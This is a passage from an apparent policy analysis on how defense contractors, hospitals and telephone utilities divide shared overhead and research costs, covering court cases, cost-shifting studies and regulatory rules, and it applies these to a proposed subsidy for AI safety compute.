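In fiscal 1990, while the ceilings were still in place, 121 contractors spent $7.3 billion on independent research and related costs, according to trial judge Braden in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States*. The government reimbursed only the part charged to its contracts. In 2017 Congress told the Defense Contract Audit Agency to include contractors' research and bidding costs in its annual report, as the consultancy Redstone GCI explains in *DFARS Case 2017-D018*. A safety subsidy could usefully copy that requirement, since otherwise nobody outside the tax authority would know what the program cost.

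### A rocket motor for Mitsubishi

The FAR and standard 420 both exclude from independent research any effort "required in the performance of a contract". Contractors and the government argued for decades about what that phrase means. The rocket maker ATK Thiokol won the argument on appeal.

In the mid-1990s ATK decided to upgrade its Castor IVA-XL, a motor that straps onto a larger rocket for extra thrust. It saw a market for the motor and offered it to customers including McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries wanted the motor for Japanese government rockets. It agreed to pay for fitting the motor to those rockets but refused to pay for the general upgrade and its test firing. ATK began that work in July 1997, after the two companies had agreed on a statement of work, and they signed the final contract in October 1998.

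ATK charged the upgrade to independent research, which spread the cost over all its contracts, including those with the US government. Its disclosed practice was to treat development as an indirect cost unless a contract specifically required it, a contract paid for it, or it had no foreseeable benefit beyond one piece of work. The Defense Department reviewed this practice periodically from 1990 to 1997 and approved it. But in 1999 a contracting officer moved to disallow the cost of the upgrade. The officer reasoned that the Mitsubishi contract required the upgrade because ATK could not deliver the motors without it.

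The government lost at trial in 2005 and again in the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. In *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States*, Bryson (2010) wrote for the appeals court that the phrase was ambiguous and that its drafting history did not settle its meaning. When officials wrote the phrase in 1971, they rejected an industry request to limit it to work "specifically required" by a contract. They also rejected the Comptroller General's suggestion to extend it to work that a contract "implicitly required".

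Bryson settled the question by comparing research costs with the cost of preparing bids. The regulations define both with the same phrase, and an official interpretation of standard 402 assigns the cost of a bid to an existing contract only if that contract specifically requires the bid. The court saw no reason to read the phrase differently for research. Mitsubishi's contract did not specifically require ATK's upgrade, so the upgrade was independent research.

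The government had warned that this reading would let contractors "game the system" by moving commercial costs into overhead. Bryson replied that the government supports independent research because it can benefit many contracts, including the government's own. Charging a whole upgrade to the first buyer would also be unreasonable. If an upgrade costs $20 million and the company expects to sell 50 motors, each motor's share is $400,000. If the first customer orders five and has to cover the full cost, the share rises to $4 million per motor, and that customer will probably buy elsewhere.

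That is a good answer when later customers appear, but ATK charged the cost to its current contracts based on a forecast of future sales. If no other customer had bought the motor, the US government would still have paid part of the cost of upgrading it for Mitsubishi.

### Tankers at the Navy's expense

Newport News Shipbuilding had used similar reasoning on a larger scale and lost in a federal trial court seven years before the ATK appeal. In the early 1990s it tried to return to commercial shipbuilding with an oil tanker called the Double Eagle. In October 1994 it signed contracts to build four for companies affiliated with Eletson, a Greek shipper, at $36 million each. A year later it agreed to build five for Van Ommeren Shipping at $42.9 million each.

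The yard charged about $74 million of tanker design to independent research and passed most of this cost on to the Navy through overhead. By the government's count, the yard charged 1,640,990 hours of engineers' design work to research and 216,710 hours, or 12 percent of the total, to the tanker contracts. The yard's expert gave slightly different totals but much the same ratio.

Engineering hours for the first Eletson ship fell from 120,000 in an early estimate to 10,000 in a May 1995 budget. The government saw this as proof that the yard had moved the cost of a money-losing contract into research. The yard replied that it had always meant to design a whole class of tankers and charge each buyer only for the changes that buyer wanted.

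Ellis ruled that "required in the performance of a contract" includes work that the contract never mentions but the company must do to fulfill it. A shipyard may therefore design a new antenna for a class of ships as independent research until it signs a contract for one of those ships. After that, any further antenna design that goes into the ship counts as contract work, even if it benefits the whole class.

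Ellis worried that companies could otherwise word their contracts to get the accounting treatment they wanted, for example by listing the ships to be delivered and leaving out the design work. The yard had also argued that design work serving several contracts was not required by "a contract", in the singular. Accepting that argument would have rewarded the yard for signing four contracts with four Eletson affiliates instead of one contract for four ships.

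The two courts treat the same work as follows:

| Research or development work | Ellis, 2003 | Bryson, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Done before any contract needs it | Independent | Independent |
| Needed for a signed contract but not specified in it | Part of the contract | Independent, if disclosed practice allows |
| Specifically required by a signed contract | Part of the contract | Part of the contract |

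Newport News might have lost even under the narrower reading of the exclusion. Its contracts required it to "design, construct, equip and complete" the tankers, and the Eletson price included the expense of "basic designs". Ellis doubted that most of the charges would have qualified under that reading. Mitsubishi, by contrast, had expressly refused to pay for ATK's upgrade. In *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005), the law firm Crowell & Moring compared Newport News with ATK's trial victory and called the pair proof that "bad facts make bad law".

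The companies also differed in what they had told the government. ATK had disclosed its practice, and officials had reviewed it for years. Newport News wrote to the Navy in November 1994 about continuing to use a research account for the tanker project, but didn't mention the Eletson contracts signed a month earlier. The yard's vice president of contracts wrote in 1995 that "multiple interpretations are possible", and its consultants at Arthur Andersen found its approach theoretically appropriate. But the consultants also said that the word "design" in the Eletson contract supported the government's view, and that the yard should consider disclosing what it was doing. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the government's complaint, senior staff and the consultants had warned that the charges could lead to a lawsuit.

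Ellis left open whether the yard had knowingly submitted false claims, and the case ended before trial. In August 2003, a month after the ruling, the yard agreed to pay $60 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Northrop Grumman to Pay $80 Million for Overcharging the U.S* (2003). (The other $20 million concerned defective target drones.) Government auditors were questioning the tanker charges by 1997, but the government didn't sue until February 2003. By then it was too late to sue over claims the Navy had paid before December 15, 1995.

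Under a rule like Ellis's for shared AI clusters, safety work would no longer count as independent research once the company needed it to deliver a model it had already sold. Under Bryson's rule, the work would lose that status only if the customer's contract specifically required it. AI companies sell mostly on their own standard terms, which seldom specify research, so Bryson's rule would exclude very little safety work from independent research.

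Neither rule separates safety work from capabilities work. Both classify work by whether it belongs to a particular sale, so a project to make models more powerful can count as independent, as can a project to make them safer. A subsidy program could use the same criterion to exclude safety tests that customers already pay for, but it would still need a separate definition of safety work.

### Fewer rules for fewer contractors

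The government has recently cut these rules back. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR that would keep only what statutes require or sound purchasing needs. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 then raised the thresholds for the Cost Accounting Standards, and the board that writes the standards put the change into effect in the Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026), published on September 1:

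| Requirement | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any coverage by the standards | $2.5 million | $35 million |
| Full coverage | $50 million | $100 million |
| Disclosure Statement | $50 million | $100 million |
| Waiver by an agency head without the board's approval | Up to $15 million | Up to $100 million |

The same act raised the threshold for certified cost and pricing data from $2 million to $10 million, according to *FY26 NDAA*, by the law firm Taft. Contractors supply this data when they negotiate a price.

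The board said it wanted to lower compliance costs and make entry easier for new and mid-sized contractors. It estimated that raising the threshold for any coverage would exempt about 60 percent of the covered business units but keep over 90 percent of the covered dollars. In its data for fiscal 2020 to 2024, doubling the threshold for full coverage cuts the number of companies or units from 773 to 564, but the value of their contracts only from $1.22 trillion to $1.21 trillion. A rule for AI clusters could likewise exempt small developers and still cover nearly all the compute, since a few companies own or rent most of it.

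Contractors between the two thresholds have "modified" coverage and must follow only four of the standards, as the Cost Accounting Standards Board explained when it proposed the change. One of the four is Standard 402, so these contractors must still treat like costs alike. They do not have to follow the detailed rules for dividing overhead in Standards 403, 410 and 418, but the FAR's general principles still apply.

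The board is also removing standards that duplicate generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules for American companies' financial statements. A 2017 law requires the board to align its standards with GAAP where practicable. In July 2026 it rescinded standards 408 and 411 and most of 404 and 409, according to Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411* (2026). These four standards covered paid leave, materials, and the recording and depreciation of buildings and equipment. ExecutiveGov reports that the change eliminated 68 of their 72 requirements. In September the board rescinded standard 407, on standard costs for labor and materials, and moved the few parts it kept into standard 418.

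The standards on shared costs and independent research remain. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Conformance of Cost Accounting Standards to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles* (2026) explains that GAAP now covers how to measure costs and assign them to accounting periods. Dividing a cost between two contracts is a different task that investors seldom need done. For the same reason, an AI company's audited accounts can give its total compute bill without showing how much went to safety.

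The standards do not apply to contracts for commercial products and services, or to fixed-price contracts that a company wins in adequate competition without submitting certified cost data. An AI company that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else could therefore be a large defense supplier without having to divide its compute costs under these rules.

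## Did firms shift costs when the rules let them?

The Newport News lawsuit shows that one shipyard moved commercial design work into overhead that the Navy helped pay for. To learn how common this is, economists and accounting researchers have looked for the same behavior in data on many firms. They found a strong incentive to shift costs and several signs that firms respond to it, but they disagree about how much firms shift.

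Part of the disagreement is over what "cost shifting" means. In the strict sense, it means moving recorded costs to where someone else pays them, without changing the work. Many researchers also use the term when a firm changes the work itself so that the paying customer bears more of the cost.

### How labor attracts overhead

In the 1980s most defense contractors divided the bulk of their overhead in proportion to direct labor, the pay of people who work on one particular product. Rogerson (1992), in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, shows that a contractor could profit from wasting money under this method.

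Suppose a factory makes one product for the Defense Department and another for commercial buyers. Each needs $100 of direct labor, and the factory divides its $300 of overhead in proportion to direct labor, so each product bears $150 of overhead and costs $250. The department pays whatever its product costs, while competition fixes the commercial price. The factory now spends another $100 on defense workers who contribute nothing. Defense work now accounts for two thirds of the direct labor, so it bears $200 of overhead, and its price rises from $250 to $400. The factory has spent $100 and received $150 more, and the extra $50 is overhead that the commercial product used to bear.

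Rogerson's general version needs four quantities:

- R is total overhead divided by total direct labor, or the overhead that each dollar of labor attracts.
- Lᵢ is the direct labor on product *i*, which therefore bears R × Lᵢ of overhead.
- sᵢ is how much the price of product *i* rises when its recorded cost rises by $1. It is 1 for a fully reimbursed contract and 0 for a commercial product with a fixed price.
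- A is the average of sᵢ over all the firm's products, weighted by their direct labor.

A dollar of useless labor on product *i* then changes profit by:

R × (sᵢ − A) − (1 − sᵢ)

The first term is the gain from moving overhead. The wasted dollar of labor moves R dollars of overhead onto product *i*, where the firm recovers sᵢ of each dollar instead of the average, A. The second term is the part of the wasted dollar that the customer doesn't pay back. In the factory, R is 1.5, the defense product's sᵢ is 1 and A is 0.5, so the first wasted dollar earns 75 cents. Each further dollar earns less, because the same overhead is spread over more labor and defense work already bears more of it. Over the whole $100, the gain averages 50 cents per dollar.

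But waste is seldom the firm's best choice. If the extra dollar of labor replaces a dollar of purchased materials, direct costs don't change and the firm gains R × (sᵢ − A). Rogerson therefore expects contractors to use too few machines on defense products and to make parts they could buy more cheaply. On commercial products, they would do the reverse.

To see how strong the incentive was, Rogerson used the 1987 accounts of four large aerospace contractors. A dollar of direct labor there attracted $1.17 of overhead. On a fully reimbursed contract, the extra dollar would have raised profit by these amounts:

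| What the extra $1 of labor does | Extra profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 20 to 44 cents |
| Replaces $1 of purchased materials | 19 to 41 cents |
| Replaces $1 of overhead, such as machinery | 39 to 82 cents |
| Brings subcontracted work in-house | 8 to 17 cents |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about A. Government work made up about 83 percent of major contractors' business. If all of that work was fully reimbursed, A was 0.83, and contractors gained 1.17 × 0.17 = 20 cents from useless labor. If they recovered only 50 cents of each extra dollar of cost on half of that work, A was 0.62 and the gain was 44 cents.

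These figures measure contractors' incentive to waste money. Rogerson did not estimate how much they actually wasted, and auditors presumably prevented some waste. But Rogerson considers auditors much better at checking that a firm spent the money than at judging whether it needed to, and in this model the firm reports all its spending honestly.

### Three ways to move a cost

The same factory could get more money from the government by relabeling existing work, by changing how it does the work, or by taking on a different mix of work. This table gives an example of each:

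| What the factory does | Extra spending | Extra government payment | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels: records $10 of commercial labor as defense labor | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Changes how it works: replaces a $10 bought part of the defense product with $15 of its own labor | $5 | $15.47 | $10.47 |
| Changes its mix: takes a second reimbursed contract with $100 of labor and no new overhead | $100 | $150 | $50 |

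Relabeling is the most profitable of the three per dollar, because it costs the factory nothing. It is also the only one that requires a false or doubtful record. An auditor who compared timesheets with the work might catch it, but the timesheets would be accurate in the other two cases.

Taking a second contract has the same effect on the accounts as wasting $100 of labor, except that the government gets a product for its money. A researcher who sees only that government payments and profits rose together can't tell whether the firm took a useful contract or paid idle workers.

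### Contractors' own research

In the 1980s, the Defense Department still set annual ceilings on the independent research costs that large contractors could recover through overhead. Almost every contractor spent more than its ceiling, so the department appeared to pay nothing toward an extra dollar of research.

Lichtenberg (1988), in *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment*, found that it did pay, but later. Contractors that spent more one year negotiated higher ceilings afterward. Using audit agency data on about 275 contractors for 1985 and 1986, Lichtenberg estimated that 1 percent more research spending raised a ceiling by 0.75 percent in the long run. The calculation then goes as follows:

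1. The ceilings added up to 71 percent of research spending, so another dollar of spending raised later ceilings by 0.75 × 0.71 = 53 cents.
2. Sales to the department were 69.5 percent of the contractors' total sales, and it paid that share of the allowed cost.
3. The long-run subsidy was therefore 0.695 × 53 = 37 cents per dollar.

A subsidy of 37 percent gives contractors a good reason to do more research, and also to label more of their engineering as research. Lichtenberg did not measure either response. The estimates contain one faint hint of relabeling. When a contractor's research ceiling was higher than the model predicted, its ceiling for bid preparation costs tended to be slightly lower (a correlation of −0.09), which suggests that some spending moved between the two categories. But the department subsidized bids at 46 percent, so a contractor had little to gain from labeling bid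 costs as research.

Two other studies did try to measure the response. Camm (1989), in *How DoD Policy Affects Private Expenditure on Independent Research and Development*, compares Lichtenberg's results with those of John Brock, at the US Air Force Academy, and of Alexander, Hill and Bodilly, at the RAND Corporation:

| | Brock | Lichtenberg | Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy in the first year | 50–80% | 10% | 10% |
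| Subsidy in the long run | – | 37% | 23% |
| Extra research spending per $1 of extra reimbursement, first year | $0.43–0.71 | – | $0.70 |
| The same, long run | – | – | $2.20 |

A contractor that receives another dollar of subsidy and raises its research spending by 70 cents has cut its own contribution by 30 cents, while one that raises spending by $2.20 has added $1.20 of its own. Camm concluded that the studies were inconsistent with one another and that officials couldn't use them to predict the effect of a policy change. All three studies also relied on the audit agency's records, in which a contractor that relabeled product engineering as research would look the same as one that hired more scientists.

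Research spending can also rise because companies want government business. Lichtenberg (1986), in *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, estimated that about 30 percent of American companies' own research spending in 1984 was related to government purchases, and that growing federal demand accounted for almost half of the increase since 1979. On this view, companies did the research partly to show they could carry out a large contract, so it was real work. Some of them might otherwise have done civilian research.

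Later evidence is mixed. Lichtenberg estimated that companies spent 9.3 cents more on their own research for each extra dollar of government sales, and 1.7 cents more for each extra dollar of other sales. *Innovation for hire*, a study of federal purchases, also finds that contractors with more federal business spend more on research, but it finds no difference in research intensity between their government and private contracts. The results may differ because Lichtenberg studied a period of large weapons competitions, when a company could win years of orders with a better design, while federal purchases as a whole include much more routine business.

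### Pensions

Thomas and Tung (1992) looked for cost shifting in pension funds, where a company can choose how much to contribute each year. When a contract reimburses costs, the government pays its share of the contribution. A contractor could therefore contribute more than it needs to while its employees work on defense contracts, then withdraw the surplus after they move to commercial work.

Suppose a company pays $10 million more than it needs to into its pension fund in a year when the government covers 80 percent of its pension costs. The government pays $8 million of that extra. Some years later, the government covers only 30 percent. If the company then withdraws the $10 million and credits the government at the current rate, it returns $3 million and keeps $5 million of public money.

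Thomas and Tung compared pension funding with the share of revenue that firms earned from defense, and found that defense contractors tended to overfund their plans. The incentive to overfund was weaker for firms that worked only for the government, since they had no commercial work to receive the benefit. Rogerson's formula would also predict this.

This is fairly good evidence that contractors respond to reimbursement, because a pension contribution is a specific decision that managers can easily change. It isn't evidence of relabeling, since the company actually pays the money into the fund. Thomas and Tung also did not show that the practice made contractors unusually profitable.

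### Did cost shifting make contractors rich?

If contractors moved commercial costs onto the government, they should have earned more than similar firms without government contracts. Lichtenberg compared the two groups in a 1992 paper, using data on almost 9,300 industry segments from 1983 to 1989. Government contractors earned 68 to 82 percent more profit per dollar of assets. Firms that made at least 84 percent of their sales to the government earned nearly three times as much as firms with no government sales.

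Lichtenberg also found that contractors used less capital the more government work they did, which fits Rogerson's prediction about machines. But both results have a simpler explanation. The government often supplies equipment to its contractors, as Greer and Liao pointed out in 1986. A firm that uses government machines owns fewer assets, so its profit per dollar of assets is higher even if it never shifts a cost.

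Cost shifting also doesn't easily explain the very high profits of the most specialized contractors, because a firm needs commercial overhead to shift to the government. At $1.17 of overhead per labor dollar, each dollar of useless labor on a reimbursed contract earns the firm 58 cents (1.17 × 0.5) if half its work is reimbursed, but only 12 cents (1.17 × 0.1) if 90 percent is. If shifting were the main source of profit, firms with a balanced mix of reimbursed and commercial work should have been the most profitable.

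McGowan and Vendrzyk tested almost exactly this in *The Relation between Cost Shifting and Segment Profitability in the Defense-Contracting Industry* (2002). They divided the businesses of 104 defense contractors into commercial segments, government segments and mixed segments. They expected cost shifting to be easiest inside the mixed segments, where the same plant and managers serve both kinds of customer. They then compared profit per dollar of assets in two periods:

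| Period | Competition for defense contracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1989 | Low | Government segments earned abnormally high profits, compared with mixed and commercial segments |
| 1994–1998 | High | No significant difference between the three |

The high profits of the 1980s were real, but they appeared where contractors had the least cost to shift. These high profits disappeared when competition increased, although contractors still had overhead to divide. McGowan and Vendrzyk concluded that weak competition was a more likely cause than cost shifting. They also found no sign that the 100 largest contractors used their presumably greater bargaining power to shift costs.

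Their result is strong evidence against cost shifting as the explanation for high defense profits, but weaker evidence on whether contractors shifted costs at all. Suppose a firm moves $10 million of overhead from a commercial segment to a government segment, and the government reimburses all of it. The government segment's costs and revenue both rise by $10 million, so its profit stays the same, while the commercial segment's profit rises by $10 million. If the firm then cuts its commercial prices to win customers, that gain may disappear from its accounts, even though the government has still paid the extra $10 million.

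The results of profit studies also depend heavily on the choice of firms, years and measure. Zhong and Gribbin (2009), who used company data from 1984 to 1998, found that firms with a larger share of defense sales earned less per dollar of assets, the opposite of Lichtenberg's result. Their model also accounted for company size, research spending, use of capital and other factors, so the two studies didn't compare the same firms in the same way.

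Some evidence suggests that contractors don't always choose the allocation key most open to manipulation. McGowan and Vendrzyk (1999), in *An examination of the economic consequences associated with government contractors' choice*, found that firms tended to divide costs by total cost input even where their cost structure suggested that a single cost element might be enough. Total cost input counts labor and materials alike, so a firm that uses it can't shift more overhead onto a contract by making a part instead of buying it at the same price, although it can still gain by relabeling costs.

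### Years with cost-plus contracts

Chen and Gunny (2014) re-examined the question using publicly traded companies that held federal contracts between 2005 and 2010. Defense agencies accounted for about 69 percent of the sample. Chen and Gunny compared years in which a company had a cost-plus contract, a form of cost-reimbursement contract, with years in which it had none.

The study uses an example to explain why it looked at years. A company spends $100 million on research, of which $20 million is for the government. If it bills the government for $25 million, it has relabeled $5 million, but its published accounts still show $100 million. If it instead does another $5 million of research that mainly helps its commercial products and bills that to the government, the accounts show $105 million, so outsiders can detect only this second practice.

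In years with cost-plus contracts, companies reported higher profits, more research spending and higher selling and administrative costs. The link between these contracts and profit was weaker where the Cost Accounting Standards applied. This suggests the standards limit cost shifting, though the companies they covered may have differed in other ways.

Chen and Gunny's findings are consistent with cost shifting, but a growing business could produce much the same pattern. A company with a large new contract may spend more that year because it needs more researchers and administrators to carry it out. Federal contracts also seem to lead companies to spend more of their own money on research. Knott (2025), in *Has Corporate Science Really Declined*, cites an estimate by Levy and Terleckyj of 27 cents for each federal contract dollar.

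### Hospitals and the Federal Reserve

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, provided a better test when it changed its payment rules in 1983. It had reimbursed hospitals for their reported costs, but now it paid fixed amounts for inpatients and reimbursed only the cost of treating outpatients. Hospitals could therefore collect more by assigning overhead to outpatients, because Medicare still paid its share of that overhead but paid nothing extra for overhead assigned to inpatients.

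Eldenburg and Kallapur (1997) compared hospitals' revenue and cost allocations before and after the change. Medicare outpatient revenue grew faster than revenue from other patients, which suggests that hospitals changed their mix of work by treating more Medicare patients without admitting them. Hospitals also assigned more cost to outpatient care, which looks more like relabeling than a change in the work they did.

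Most of the defense studies can't separate the two, because they have no sudden change in the rules and no direct data on how firms divided their costs. Even the hospital data don't separate them perfectly. If hospitals moved more complicated procedures to outpatient clinics, those clinics may really have needed more staff and equipment. The change in mix was not necessarily harmful, since many patients would rather go home the same day.

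In health policy, "cost shifting" often means hospitals charging private insurers more after public programs cut their payments. The economist Austin Frakt reviewed the research in 2011 and found that this happened, but at low levels. A hospital that already charges private insurers as much as they will pay can't raise prices when Medicare pays less. This research concerns the prices hospitals charge, not how they divide their costs, so it gives little guidance on the effect of an allocation rule.

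The Federal Reserve faced a similar choice after a 1980 law required it to charge banks for services such as clearing checks, some of which banks could buy from private competitors. Cavalluzzo, Ittner and Larcker (1998) found signs that the Federal Reserve moved overhead from services with more competition to those with less. The Federal Reserve has no ordinary shareholders who would gain from this, but managers may have reason enough to shift costs if they want to keep customers or show that a service covers its costs.

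### How large the effect is, and when it grows

The studies can be sorted by what they are able to detect:

| Evidence | Relabeling | Changed way of working | Changed mix of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comparisons | Can't separate it | Can't separate it | Can't separate it |
| Capital per dollar of sales | No | Partly | Partly |
| Pension contributions | No | Yes | No |
| Total spending in cost-plus years | No | Partly | Partly |
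| Hospital revenue and allocations around a rule change | Partly | No | Yes |
| Project records and internal documents, as in the Newport News case | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Relabeling is the hardest to find in published data, because it leaves a company's total costs unchanged. A convincing study would need job-level records from before and after a rule change, and an independent measure of the work. The government adopted higher thresholds for the Cost Accounting Standards in 2026, so auditors could test for relabeling by comparing newly exempt contractors with slightly larger ones that are still covered.

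Nobody has reliably estimated how much cost contractors shifted in total. The size of the incentive is clearer. Rogerson calculated it at 20 to 44 cents per dollar of useless labor, and Lichtenberg at 37 cents per dollar of independent research. The most likely reading of the evidence is that firms do respond, especially where managers can easily change a single decision such as a pension contribution, but that cost shifting explains only a small part of the high defense profits of the 1980s.

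The incentive to shift costs grows with the difference in the shares customers pay of an extra dollar of cost, and disappears if they all pay the same share. It also grows when the allocation key is small compared with the cost pool, because each unit of the key then carries more overhead. Rogerson cites a forecast that automation would reduce manufacturing labor to 27 percent of its earlier level by 2020, which would make each labor dollar carry 3.7 times as much overhead. Weak auditing and vague definitions make costs easier to shift.

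A tax credit pays back a much smaller share of costs than a fully reimbursed contract, which changes what is profitable. Suppose a government pays 25 percent of safety costs and nothing toward other work, and a company divides its overhead in proportion to spending on GPU-hours, 6 percent of which goes to safety. The average recovery, A, is 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015. The company would bear 75 cents of each dollar spent on useless safety computing, and would gain 0.25 − 0.015 = 0.235 dollars for each dollar of overhead that this spending attracted. The waste would therefore be profitable only if each dollar of it attracted more than $3.19 of overhead. Relabeling existing capabilities computing as safety would be profitable at any overhead rate. If each dollar of GPU-hours attracted $1 of overhead, relabeling $1 million of computing would add $2 million to the claim and earn the company $500,000.

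## How did telephone and electricity regulators divide common costs?

A local telephone company in the twentieth century usually had no rival for ordinary calls, so a regulator set its rates. The regulator added up the company's costs, allowed a fair profit on its investment, and approved rates that would bring in that total. Many of these companies also sold other services in competitive markets, using the same buildings, cables and staff.

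Suppose a telephone company's network costs $100 million a year and its competitive business accounts for 20 percent of the use. If the company charges the whole network to telephone service, telephone customers pay $20 million too much, and they can't switch to another supplier. The competitive business can then undercut rivals that pay for their own networks. A tax credit for safety work creates a similar incentive to charge shared costs to safety, with the government paying the excess.

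### Local and long-distance calls in Chicago

In 1923 the Illinois Commerce Commission ordered rate cuts for four classes of coin-box telephone service in Chicago, which would have cost Illinois Bell about $1.7 million a year. The commission valued the company's Chicago property at $96 million and expected the lower rates to earn 7.5 percent on it. A federal court valued the property at at least $125 million, estimated the return at less than 5.5 percent, and blocked the cuts.

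In *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state commission and the lower court should have separated local from interstate service in their calculations. The same property served both, but the state regulated local calls and the federal Interstate Commerce Commission regulated interstate calls.

In its own division, Illinois Bell calculated that interstate toll calls made up half of one percent of the calls by its Chicago subscribers and used 3.62 percent of its Chicago property. But the company assigned the telephone in each home, and the line from there to the toll switchboard, entirely to service within the state. It did this because the equipment was hard to divide, even though interstate calls used it too.

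The Court accepted that an exact division was impossible and wrote that "extreme nicety is not required", but it would not let the company ignore how people used the equipment. It also rejected a simple count of calls, because time and labor mattered too. At the lower court's valuation, moving another 1 percent of the property to interstate service would have reduced the property value that local customers had to support by $1.25 million. At a 7.5 percent return, that is about $94,000 a year.

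In an earlier case from Houston, the telephone company assigned all of its local plant to local service and credited that service with 25 percent of the revenue from long-distance calls that started in Houston. The Court found this reasonable on the facts. This method is much easier than dividing the plant, but the credit depends on long-distance prices rather than the plant's cost.

When the Chicago case returned to the Supreme Court in 1934, the Court repeated that separation had been essential. Regulators still had to divide the cost of subscribers' lines, one of the largest shared costs. A line costs the same whether the household makes one long-distance call a month or fifty. Although the aim had been to divide costs by actual use, federal regulators eventually assigned a flat 25 percent of the cost of most such lines to interstate service, regardless of use.

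### The FCC's rules for regulated and competitive services

The breakup of AT&T in 1984 made a different division urgent. AT&T gave up 22 local telephone companies, which became part of seven regional holding companies, according to *NYNEX Corporation*. In a study for state regulators, Chessler (1986) reports that the new companies' elaborate corporate structures surprised most observers. Federal judge Harold Greene described regulated telephone service as "at best a pedestrian sideline" in their business philosophies.

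In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, adopted its Joint Cost Order for companies that sold both regulated and unregulated services. The resulting rules are in Part 64 of the federal telecommunications regulations. A company works through them in this order, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) sets out:

1. Assign each cost directly to regulated or unregulated activities whenever possible.
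2. Group the remaining common costs into homogeneous categories, and divide each category by direct analysis of where its costs come from.
3. If direct analysis is impossible, link the category to another one that causes it.
4. If no such link exists, use a general allocator, which is the ratio of all the expenses already assigned or attributed to each side.

The table applies these steps to an invented telephone company, in millions of dollars:

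| Cost | How the company divides it | Regulated | Unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and equipment that serve one side only | Direct assignment | 600 | 60 |
| Repair crews | Job tickets show 10% unregulated work | 27 | 3 |
| Supervisors of the repair crews | Same ratio as the crews | 9 | 1 |
| Head office | General allocator, 636 to 64 | 45.4 | 4.6 |
| Total | | 681.4 | 68.6 |

Only the head office depends on the general allocator here, so the arbitrary part of the division covers $50 million of the $750 million. None of the steps uses revenue, which avoids the circularity that Braeutigam criticized in railroad regulation. But an error in the first step carries over into the last. If the company records $10 million of unregulated wages as regulated, the unregulated side's share of the head office falls from $4.6 million to $3.9 million, and regulated customers bear about $10.7 million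 too much.

### Paying for capacity before anyone uses it

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has a separate rule for shared network equipment. A company forecasts regulated and unregulated use over three years and finds the year in which unregulated use is highest compared with regulated use. It then divides its investment in switching equipment and outside cables in proportion to the forecast use in that year.

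Suppose a company installs a $100 million switch that can handle 100 units of traffic, because it plans to start an unregulated data service:

| Year | Regulated use | Unregulated use | Unregulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 5 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 20% |

If the company divided its investment in the switch by current use, the data service would bear only $5.9 million of it in the first year. Telephone customers would pay for most of the spare capacity that the company had built for the data service. Under the FCC's rule, the data service bears $20 million from the start.

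This rule is a clever way to deal with idle capacity, but it relies on the company's own forecast. If a company predicts slow growth for its unregulated service, its telephone customers pay more of the cost. The forecast also covers only three years, so the rule doesn't account for capacity that a company builds for a service it expects to launch in year five.

AI clusters have the same problem, because companies install chips in large blocks. Suppose a company opens a cluster of 100,000 chips and at first runs only safety tests, on 5,000 of them, while it prepares a training run for the other 95,000. Dividing the cost by current use would charge the entire cluster to safety. A rule like the FCC's would divide it by forecast use in the year when capabilities use is highest relative to safety use, so safety would be charged 5 percent.

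### Putting the competitive business in a separate company

Regulators can also require a company to put its competitive business in a separate subsidiary. The FCC did this for "enhanced" services, which process information as well as carry it. According to the FCC's 1990 account, the subsidiary needed its own officers, books and marketing, and its own operating, installation and maintenance staff. The regulated companies and their affiliates could not develop software for each other. They could share other research and development only if the subsidiary fully paid for it.

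A subsidiary with its own staff leaves fewer shared costs to divide, but it also gives up the savings from sharing. A separate safety company would have to train its own base model or pay its parent to use one, and if it paid, someone would have to set the price. The FCC's condition on shared research raised the same difficulty, because someone had to decide what counted as full payment.

The Supreme Court had already questioned prices between related companies in the Illinois Bell case. AT&T owned 99 percent of Illinois Bell, which paid AT&T 4.5 percent of its gross revenue for telephone instruments and for engineering, financial and other services. For Chicago in 1923, this came to about $1,724,000. Illinois Bell estimated that it could have supplied its own instruments for $709,000, which left $1,015,000 for the services. The Court agreed that the services were valuable, but it told the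 lower court to find out what they had cost AT&T and how much of that cost belonged to Chicago's intrastate business.

Illinois Bell also bought nearly all its equipment from Western Electric, another AT&T subsidiary. Western Electric charged less than other manufacturers, and its profit across all its business averaged no more than 7 percent. The Court said that neither fact settled whether the prices were fair. Western Electric had special advantages in selling to the Bell companies, so its profit on those sales could be much higher than its average. If it could make a switchboard for $80,000 while others charged $110,000, it could undercut them with a price of $100,000 and still earn a 25 percent markup.

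The same problem returned after the breakup of AT&T. NYNEX, one of the seven holding companies, owned New York Telephone and New England Telephone. Judge Wald recounts in a later appeals court opinion that the FCC brought an enforcement action against both in 1990, alleging that they had overpaid an unregulated NYNEX affiliate that handled their purchasing.

Suppose a holding company's affiliate buys cable for $100 and resells it to the telephone company for $120. If the telephone company's rates follow its costs, its customers pay the extra $20 and the holding company keeps it as profit. The telephone company's books accurately show that it paid $120, so an auditor would have to examine the affiliate's costs to find the problem. A safety laboratory that bought computing time from its parent company would need the same kind of audit.

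### Cutting the link between cost and price

Price caps remove much of a company's incentive to shift costs. The regulator sets a ceiling on prices and adjusts it each year by a formula, typically inflation minus an expected gain in productivity. With 3 percent inflation and a 2 percent productivity target, the ceiling rises by 1 percent, regardless of the costs the company records.

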